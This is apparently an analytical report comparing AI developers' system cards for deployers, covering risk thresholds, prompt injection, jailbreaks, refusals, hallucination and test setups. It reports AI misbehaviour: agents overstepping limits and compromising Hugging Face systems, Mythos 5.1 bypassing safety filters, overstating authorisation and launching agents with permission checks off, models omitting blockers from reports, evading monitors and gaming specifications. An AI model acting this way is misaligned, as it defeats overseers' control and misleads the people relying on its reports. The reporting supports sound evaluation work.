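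This task is close to the second route to Critical, and the results match OpenAI's ratings, which put GPT-5.6 Sol only at High. AISI did not include GPT-6.2 Sol. It also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results are evidence about the capability threshold, not about what an ordinary customer could do.

OpenAI released both generations of Astra despite their Critical rating, but the rating affected their development. OpenAI explained in the GPT-6 Astra card that its framework requires safeguards for a model like this even in internal use. It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running a cyber test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. At launch, it planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers,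 then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

Some of these protections affect ordinary deployers. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions as well as misuse, and warned that this might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which the customer-service firm would use, the task stops. The firm's agent would seldom do anything resembling a cyberattack, but the firm would still need to know what happens to a half-finished refund. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to a report that stricter cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 may also affect some security testing.

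Anthropic's Fable 5.2 card covers cybersecurity in its own chapter, separate from the verdicts under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Those verdicts include no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, though it is one of the two main fields in which Anthropic gives Mythos users looser safeguards than Fable users.

### AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and these differ more than the biological ones. In April 2025 OpenAI defined High self-improvement as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google's automation level is much more demanding because it requires a model to replace whole research teams. Anthropic's Autonomy Threat Model 2 covers the danger that AI will automate or greatly accelerate research.

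GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High in this category. The card lists tests for that threshold, along with "additional informational assessments". OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and more checks on the model's alignment. Mowshowitz thought these measures worthwhile but probably too weak for the situations that matter most.

Anthropic decided in the same month that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the company's own threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed strongly, citing an estimate that METR, the testing organisation, had made a few days earlier. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At the lower figure, about two years of progress at the old pace would take one. This is a substantial acceleration, but the estimate's range is wide enough to leave room for disagreement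 about whether it meets the threshold.

Further testing may not settle such disputes soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Benchmarks are less informative once models can do most of their tasks, and the effect on a company's research depends on how its staff use the model.

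A company choosing a model for customer service can mostly ignore this category, because Astra's High rating is no evidence that it would handle refunds better or worse than Sol.

### Misalignment and Anthropic's Risk Report

OpenAI's framework has no separate category for misalignment, though its safeguards against Critical cyber harm also cover a model that acts without authorisation. Anthropic does rate misalignment, but by the risk of catastrophe rather than by an ability. The Opus 5.5 card relies on the August 2026 Risk Report for its rating of "low". Anthropic kept that rating in the Fable 5.2 card, in a section that Mowshowitz calls a "delta", meaning that it describes what has changed since the previous assessment.

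This arrangement saves Anthropic from repeating a very long argument with every release, but a reader of the card sees only the conclusion and the latest changes. If researchers find a weakness in the Risk Report, the ratings that depend on it become less certain, even if every test result in the card is correct. The METR members' review of the August report is therefore also relevant to Opus 5.5.

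The rating used to be "very low". It comes from the Risk Report, which covers internal models, security and safeguards as well as Anthropic's products. The risk could go up because a model became better at evading oversight, because staff gave models more access to important systems, or because Anthropic became less confident in its safeguards. Only some of these changes would affect a customer, so the new rating doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's newer products are more dangerous to use. Even a "low" rating is compatible with frequent small failures, because it covers only the risk of catastrophe.

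### xAI and Meta

xAI's Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, contains test scores for most of the same dangers but no named thresholds. xAI wrote that it had released the model with "safeguards appropriate for its capability threshold", without identifying the threshold. Its overall conclusion was that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations.

xAI compared Grok 4.20 with people on biology tests. The model scored 54% on a virology troubleshooting test, against a human baseline of 22%, and matched the human score of 79% on a test of laboratory protocols. xAI warned that these baselines probably underestimate specialists working in their own field, and it added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. It also wrote that the model did worse than people on genetic cloning problems, but its table gives 67% for the model and 60% for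 people.

xAI assessed cybersecurity risk with CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. Grok 4.20 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk because its result did not exceed the current frontier. This may be a fair estimate of the harm one more model adds, since attackers could use a rival's model instead. But it does not show that Grok 4.20 is safe, and if every developer reasoned this way, each could release a model as dangerous as the most dangerous one already available.

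xAI tested manipulation with a game in which Grok tried to get another AI model to say a codeword. Grok won 8% of the games, and xAI reasoned that a model this bad at a simple game was unlikely to pose a serious risk of advanced persuasion. The opponent was a version of Grok 3 Mini, so the result is rather weak evidence about persuading people.

The card does not assess AI research. It has no radiological or nuclear tests, although the title of its weapons chapter includes both. The results on dangerous capabilities cover only the single-agent mode. xAI also sells a multi-agent mode, and customers who use it cannot learn from the card whether several agents working together are better at tasks such as hacking.

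xAI has since published a card for Grok 4.6, in August, and Meta one for Muse Spark 1.3, in September, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index. Meta's approach to thresholds was unusual from the start. The framework it published in February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and began with specific catastrophes. A model was High risk if it significantly helped someone towards one of these without making it possible, and Critical if it alone made one possible. Meta undertook not to release a High-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a Critical one.

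### The definitions side by side

The table lists the main thresholds with a recent verdict, and Google's for comparison. OpenAI's definition of the AI research threshold is from April 2025.

| Domain | Threshold | Definition | Latest verdict | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI: High | Could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: reached | Released with safeguards |
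| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic: CB-1 | Could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: reached, with some uncertainty | General release with restrictions; looser version for vetted users |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic: CB-2 | Could do the work of scarce experts in developing new weapons | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: not reached | No further restrictions from this threshold |
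| Biology and chemistry | Google: CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Gives people with modest resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gemini 4 Argon: cannot rule out, in biology | Released on the basis of a safety case |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI: Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out new attacks from a broad goal | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: reached | Released with safeguards, which also apply during development |
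| Cybersecurity | Google: Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gemini 4 Argon: cannot rule out | Released on the basis of a safety case |
| Cybersecurity | xAI: none named | Comparison with the scores of other frontier models | Grok 4.20: no substantial increase in risk | Released |
| AI research | OpenAI: High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant | GPT-6.2 Astra: reached; Sol: not reached | Released with closer monitoring |
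| AI research | Anthropic: Autonomy Threat Model 2 | Concerns AI that automates or greatly accelerates research | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: not reached | No bar to release |
| AI research | Google: automation level | Could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI | Gemini 3 Pro: not reached | No bar to release |
| Misalignment | Anthropic: overall risk rating | Risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, after safeguards | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: "low" | Released |

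### Comparing the labels

The labels are least comparable in AI research. A model could give every researcher the equivalent of a very good engineer but still need people to choose and interpret the experiments. It would be High under OpenAI's 2025 definition but below Google's automation level. Google's finding for Gemini 4 Argon, that AI was taking over some components of research with people still involved, could describe such a model.

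The same thing could have happened in biology in 2025. OpenAI rated GPT-5 as High in August, and Google found in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. Neither company had clear evidence that its model would help a novice do severe harm, and both added safeguards. The labels gave customers no good reason to think Gemini 3 Pro was the less capable model. They differed at least partly because OpenAI applied its label as a precaution, while Google judged that it had enough evidence to rule out the threshold.

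In cybersecurity, a model at OpenAI's Critical level would probably also reach Google's Cyber Uplift Level 1, because a model that can break into hardened systems unaided would presumably help a human attacker a great deal. But a model could reach Google's level without reaching OpenAI's if it helped skilled attackers enough while failing at some step of every attack it tried alone.

OpenAI and Meta's 2025 framework both use the rating "Critical", but they define it differently. OpenAI's rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, while Meta's took into account whether safeguards could reduce the risk. Meta promised to stop developing a model with a Critical rating, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is rated Critical in cybersecurity and is on general sale. Someone who knew only Meta's definition would think OpenAI had released a model that it should have abandoned.

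### Common or separate thresholds

Developers have good reasons to keep their own thresholds. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot filter what people do with it later, so it should set its thresholds at a lower level of ability than a company that serves the model from its own computers. Thresholds for AI research also depend on how a company works, because an assistant that transforms one laboratory may make little difference in another. Nobody yet knows which definitions best predict harm, so if every company adopted the same one, they could all miss the same important danger.

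But a developer then chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own product has passed. It can also change the definition, as Google did between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. A common threshold would make such changes visible and give regulators and customers a single standard. It would also rule out xAI's argument based on the current frontier, because a danger would count even if a competitor's model already posed it.

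Common thresholds seem most practical where the definitions are already similar. In biology, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are close enough that one wording could probably replace both, but the thresholds for AI research are still too far apart. Common tests would be easier to agree on. AISI ran three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy network, and there is no obvious reason it could not also run Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's models on it and publish the results together, leaving each company to apply its own threshold. Developers have begun similar work on safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would help deployers more directly than a common definition of catastrophe.

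## What do the documents say about how a model behaves in ordinary products?

Launch documents contain results that bear on ordinary customer-service conversations, mostly in the chapters on safeguards, agents and alignment. In these conversations, shoppers ask where a parcel is, paste in an old email, claim that someone promised them a refund, or mention in passing that they can't cope. They seldom ask about viruses or browser exploits. The results are usually rates from large batches of test conversations, and a reader can interpret a rate only by knowing who wrote the conversations and what counted as a failure.

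### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a danger for an agent that can move money. Someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an attached invoice, and the model follows them as if they came from the company deploying it. Testers measure this by planting hidden instructions, giving the model a legitimate task and counting how often the attack succeeds. OpenAI calls these attacks indirect. It also tests direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the product's rules, such as when a shopper types that the refund limit no longer applies.

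OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that resistance to indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that resistance to direct attacks was 99.99%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models against injection. Astra had therefore been trained against this kind of attacker, and a person using other methods might succeed more often. OpenAI had the security firm Gray Swan run separate tests, which provide a partial check. It also dropped two older tests, one of them on search and function-calling (the use of outside software), because they had become too easy for recent models. Firms can therefore no longer track those scores from one release to the next.

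Anthropic's recent results on prompt injection are also good. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 in September 2026. In the opening summary of its announcement, Anthropic described the new model simply as more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection. In the system card's executive summary, it reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card, but warned that the model is "more likely than previous models to follow malicious" instructions.

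Both statements can be true if the injection tests do not cover the weakness, or if it affects too few cases to change a total. For a deployer, the important detail is where the malicious instructions have to appear, since a model might ignore instructions on a web page but follow the same instructions in a chat message. A firm that read only the announcement would have no reason to look for this detail in the card.

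The firm might also find useful information outside the launch documents. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists "pasted text in user messages" among the differences from Opus 5 that they may need to handle. Shoppers often paste in emails and receipts, so the firm should test this case even if the caveat refers to something else.

### Jailbreaks and wrongful refusals

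OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. In the first, it gives the model a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and reports the share that the model refuses. Half of the prompts come from an attacking system that wasn't used in the model's training, so the test also gives some idea of how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks. In the second, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several messages. When the attacker is allowed ten attempts, for example, the model must withstand all ten to pass.

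GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests. Its lead on the fixed prompts is partly a result of the test design, because the attacking systems had instructions to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI warned that those models' scores do not represent ordinary use. According to OpenAI's overview, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the company found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in GPT-6.2 and adjusted when both new models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly made up for the decline. An upgrade can therefore be worse than the old model on one measure while improving on most others.

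These tests reveal little about whether a shopper could talk an agent into an undeserved discount. A developer trains its model to refuse help with weapons, but it has no reason to train it to refuse discounts, and only the firm deploying the agent knows which discounts are undeserved. The tests of direct injection are more relevant, because they measure whether the model follows the product's own rules when a user argues against those rules.

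A model that refuses more readily may also refuse harmless requests, so developers usually report both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that stay within its policies. OpenAI takes the test conversations from real use and picks difficult ones, including many that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be in a typical product. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgemental warnings.

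Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 were more mixed. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but it responded to harmful ones slightly less safely than Opus 5, mainly when they concerned illegal substances. As an agent, it helped with legitimate security tasks, including ones an attacker might also want done, more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. A network equipment maker might find it a helpful support agent, but would rely more on its own checks to stop abuse.

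Some refusals come from the separate filters around a model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic measured needless refusals on Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, so Fable 5.1 customers could see more such refusals than the card suggests.

According to the same card, Anthropic adds safety instructions to the system prompt on Claude.ai, its own chat product. The system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before each conversation. These instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and over longer exchanges. This is some evidence that the customer-service firm, which writes its own system prompt, would benefit from writing it carefully.

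### Hallucination

Hallucination is probably the failure that shoppers would meet most often, but the documents contain rather little about it. The GPT-6 Astra card covers it in about a page, and OpenAI's table of contents lists only one subheading, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Cases from real use are more realistic than quiz questions, but people can flag only the errors they notice, and a shopper who is given the wrong deadline for returns may never find out.

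Anthropic tests factual accuracy with closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was lower than Mythos 5's by less than the margin of error, and higher than any other Claude model's.

Two models that behave quite differently can get the same net score. Suppose one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, while another gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, both score 50. A student revising for an exam might prefer the second model, but the customer-service firm would almost certainly prefer the first, because an agent that declines can pass the shopper to a colleague, while a wrong answer about a refund may cost the firm money and force it to apologise.

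Closed-book questions are also not much like the firm's work, since its agent answers mainly from order records. Its typical error would be to misread a record or invent one. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated situations, covers errors closer to these. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", which would include referring to a document that nobody had supplied.

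Early users may notice problems that a card barely covers. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that programmers had complained that GPT-6.2 was unstable, communicated poorly and hallucinated more. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called Astra practically unusable eight minutes after its launch, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found it very erratic. Neither remark measures hallucination, and eight minutes is too short to learn much about a model's accuracy. But a firm considering GPT-6.2 would have good reason to run its own questions through both versions first.

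### Mental health and younger users

A distressed person may write to a shop's agent even though it is not a counsellor. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced new tests of how ChatGPT handles mental distress and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts, and it reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. This relative figure doesn't show how many unsatisfactory responses remained. A 70% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

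OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The model has to connect the signs across messages and calm the situation, and it did significantly better than its predecessors on every set. OpenAI also ran the test with a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. Deployers should find out whether their own product has a similar safeguard, because a product that starts each chat afresh would lose the earlier signs.

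The Astra card also has mental-health tests in which simulated users deliberately make the conversation difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, lists another test, MentalHealthBench, among its sections.

Such figures can change after launch. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had configured the tests wrongly. A company that chose Astra for a health product based on the original scores would need to reconsider that choice.

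Tests for users under 18 are even newer. OpenAI first published dedicated ones in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. They cover six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on restricted goods and challenges. The last category would matter to a shop that sells knives or alcohol. But OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors in place. Those apply when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and an online shop often doesn't know how old its customers are.

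Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5's results on child safety and mental health were comparable to those of Opus 5. This is useful to a firm that already runs Opus 5 and has been satisfied with it, but a new customer has to open the older card to find out what Opus 5's results were.

### Keeping to restrictions

Some of the largest improvements are in whether a model stays within the limits of its task. After its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its limits to complete it. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra never did.

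This change is striking, but it is hard to apply to refunds. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of how one such test relates to the incident and to Astra's training. The test tempts the model with a forbidden opportunity while it works on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI also added a warning that the absence of failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

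OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also covers more ordinary work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions, which are much closer to the customer-service firm's concerns.

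Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit restriction, but it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A refund agent could keep to a £50 limit when acting on its own initiative but exceed it when a shopper writes that the manager has already approved £200.

Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These events made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the aim each time was to finish the user's task. A firm can easily miss this misbehaviour because the customer still gets what they asked for.

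Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries or do things that are hard to reverse. This result should interest the firm because a mistaken refund is hard to reverse, but the announcement's summary gives it only as a comparison.

### Honest reports of work

An agent can also follow the rules and then describe its work misleadingly. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests for deception about coding work and for what a model does when its search tool is broken. OpenAI has since added a test called "blocker deception", which appears in the October update and the GPT-6.2 card. The test checks whether the model reports an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a task, such as a missing file.

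OpenAI reported in the announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

The remedy helps people who use Codex, but the customer-service firm builds its own agent, so it would have to write similar instructions and check that they work for refunds as well as for code. Suppose the payment system is down when a shopper asks for a refund. The agent might truthfully report that it has approved the refund but leave out that the payment failed, and the shopper would wait for money that isn't coming. A firm that checks its agent only for false statements would not catch this.

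Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models: it more often followed a system prompt asking it to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Deployers write these prompts, so they can largely avoid the problem by not asking for false statements, such as telling a shop's agent to describe every item as nearly sold out.

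A model can also take a shortcut and present the result as finished work. Google includes this behaviour under "specification gaming" in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

Figures on how often a model takes shortcuts in coding tasks are most useful to a company that wants a coding agent. Other deployers can treat them as a warning about how they measure success. If the customer-service firm judges its agent by the number of tickets it closes, the agent could similarly close tickets without solving the problems. But the coding figures are a poor estimate of how often that would happen, because the checks, the incentives and the chance of detection are all different.

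Honest reports matter more when other checks are weak, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor it.

### The space for everyday behaviour

Page counts are a crude measure, but they give some idea of a developer's priorities. These are the main chapters of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026:

| Subject | Pages |
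|---|---|
| Severe risks, including cybersecurity | 45 |
| Harmful requests, vulnerable users and bias | 18 |
| Misuse of agents and prompt injection | 13 |
| Alignment, including honesty and hallucination | 49 |
| Model welfare (whether the model itself might have interests) | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The second and third rows add up to 31 pages, and some of the alignment chapter also applies to products, so everyday behaviour gets nearly as much space as severe risks. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, about 13 pages cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and health, compared with roughly 50 on alignment and monitoring.

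The amount of space each everyday problem gets does not match how often a deployer would meet it. Anthropic's card gives prompt injection nine pages, mental health four, child safety two and factual hallucination about one. Developers have some reason to give more space to injection, since attackers look for the weakest point and a successful attack can do serious damage. Hallucination is also partly the deployer's responsibility, because it depends on the documents and instructions the model receives. Even so, a firm that wants to know how often its agent will be wrong gets very little help.

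### What an average can hide

Most of these results are averages over many kinds of conversation, but a deployer usually cares about only a few kinds. Suppose that 95% of the conversations in a test are in English, where the model fails 1% of the time, and 5% are in Finnish, where it fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is just under 2%. A shop whose customers all write in Finnish would see about ten times as many failures as it expected if it relied on this figure.

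Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5.1 card that the model's output quality varies by language. The table of contents lists multilingual tests under capabilities, but none of the headings on harmful requests, prompt injection or honesty mentions language. A model that answers exam questions well in Finnish may still be easier to mislead in Finnish than in English.

The same problem arises with different types of business. A shoe shop would never notice Opus 5.5's small decline on questions about illegal substances, but an online pharmacy might encounter it every day. For the pharmacy, the decline could be much larger than the overall figure.

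A model can also behave differently in a long conversation than in response to a single message. Anthropic tests the two separately, which helps, but the results for long conversations still vary by subject. Opus 5.5 improved in those about biological weapons and got worse in those about influence operations and about tracking and surveillance. A company that sells GPS trackers would care most about the tracking and surveillance result, because some of its customers may want to track people without their consent.

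An average can also be too high, as it is in OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests. A firm still can't assume that its own rate is lower, because its customers may have the kind of conversation that OpenAI chose for its difficulty.

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection results separately for different product settings. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Averaging the two single-attempt rates would give about 9%, which is far too high for the coding environment and half the actual rate for the graphical interface.

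Anthropic separated the results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, so a firm could look up the combination closest to its own product. If the customer-service agent issued refunds by clicking through a shop's order page, the firm would want the figures for the graphical interface and could ignore the perfect score in coding.

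## Is the model that was tested the one a deployer gets?

The results in a launch document come from one version of a model, tested with particular instructions and with certain safeguards on or off. A customer may get a different version or setup. The difference in results is often small, but in some published cases it is large enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

### Earlier versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, during training, and they often start safety testing before the final one is ready. Google DeepMind had outside testers examine what it called a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Its own staff also used an earlier version for the full set of CBRN tests and for the misalignment challenges. The cybersecurity score of 11 out of 12 and the reported results on machine learning research came from the final model.

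Google relied on the earlier results because the final version "did not present a material capability change". It based this judgement on routine evaluations, including automated benchmarks, in areas such as reasoning, coding, languages and behaviour. For CBRN, it also ran limited extra tests on the final version and found too little change to justify repeating the full set.

This argument is fairly good for dangerous abilities, because a model is unlikely to become much better at guiding a novice through laboratory work without also improving on some benchmark. It is weaker for habits, because two versions with the same reasoning and coding scores could differ in how often they misreport what they have done. The outside testers' finding about strategic deception also came from the earlier version, so the customer-service firm can't tell from the report whether the released model would mislead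 shoppers more or less often than the tested one.

Other developers test closer to release. All the results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a near-final checkpoint. Anthropic tested the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless it stated otherwise. Testing the final snapshot is the most useful practice for a customer.

One set of results may also cover more than one product. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra parallel computation. It tests Pro separately when it thinks the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

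### Tests without the product's safeguards

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. For a simulated covert influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" variant that has reduced safety training and that ordinary customers cannot buy.

Developers test models with safeguards off because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model declines to plan a propaganda campaign, testers can't tell how good its plan would have been, and someone who later finds a jailbreak might get that plan. Anthropic also ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, since the underlying capability matters most to its risk assessment. xAI did the same when it measured Grok 4 Fast's knowledge of weapons and hacking.

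Tests run without the production filters probably make a model look both more open to misuse and more useful than the one a deployer gets. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, but the production filters would stop some of the requests it accepted. The same filters also stop some legitimate work. Leaving them out of a test of factual accuracy makes little difference, because a filter for weapons and malware won't detect that an agent has invented a delivery date.

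Safeguards can offset a newer model's capability gains over its predecessor. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the cybersecurity evaluations, but the two models performed about equally well with safeguards.

### Access tiers and blocked requests

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but their safeguards make them very different products for cybersecurity work.

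Fable's cyber safeguards use a probe that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the blocked request. The filters triggered so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not report separate results for it. The card's most striking figures, such as 245 working exploits in 250 attempts on a Firefox test, are therefore for Mythos 5.1 and are a poor guide to what a Fable customer would get.

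Some of the blocked requests are harmless. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers need it more often than defenders do. The network equipment maker's customers usually have only the compiled software on their devices. A customer with a good reason to check that software for flaws might still get a refusal, or an answer from the older model.

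Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin, accepting more mistaken blocks so that fewer attacks get through. It reports a needless refusal rate of zero for Fable 5.1 through its API, but it ran that test without the production filters, so the figure doesn't include these blocks.

Anthropic applies the same cyber policy to Opus 5.5 as to Opus 5, but with a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it works to reduce false alarms, so a firm that upgrades may find that the new model blocks a request the old one answered. A firm can't necessarily avoid the filters by buying a cheaper model, either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards and fallbacks, because its cyber abilities are comparable to those of Opus 5.

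A deployer's software has to handle blocked requests. Anthropic's guide to Opus 5.5 has a section for developers whose requests return "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. The equipment maker's software could respond by passing the customer to a human engineer. If the software has no code to handle a refusal, the customer might see an empty reply.

Customers with specialised needs can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so Anthropic recommended Opus 5 through that programme for security work that Fable would block. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review.

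Google's equivalent for Gemini 4 Argon is the Fairwind Program, which gave selected cyber defenders the model first. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on the programme and on Google's statement that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. An ordinary customer can't assume that the model would do the same for them, because Google based Argon's general release on its safeguards, and these might well block the work that made the discovery possible.

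### The deployer's own changes

The customer-service firm gives the model its own system prompt, tools and settings, and each can change the behaviour that the developer measured.

Anthropic tested clearly harmful requests, and harmless ones on sensitive subjects, in seven languages. It ran them through the API with no system prompt and then with the prompt from Claude.ai. For Fable 5.1 it used a nearly final version of that prompt. The harmful requests produced these rates of harmless responses, and the harmless requests these rates of refusal:

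| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of harmless responses in the table when tested without a system prompt, but it nearly matched the best model when given Claude.ai's prompt. Its failure rate fell from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 200, while its needless refusals rose only slightly.

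Anthropic graded strictly, so some of the failures were fairly mild. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. The difference on child safety is more troubling. In long conversations, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time (±6 points) through the API and 100% of the time with the Claude.ai prompt. Anthropic encourages API developers to put safeguards in their own system prompts.

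The firm uses the API, so it doesn't get Claude.ai's instructions. It does get the production filters, which Anthropic found reduced some of the same failures. The firm's own prompt might work as well for a shop as Anthropic's, or it might only briefly cover returns and delivery times, and the card's figures can't show how well it would work.

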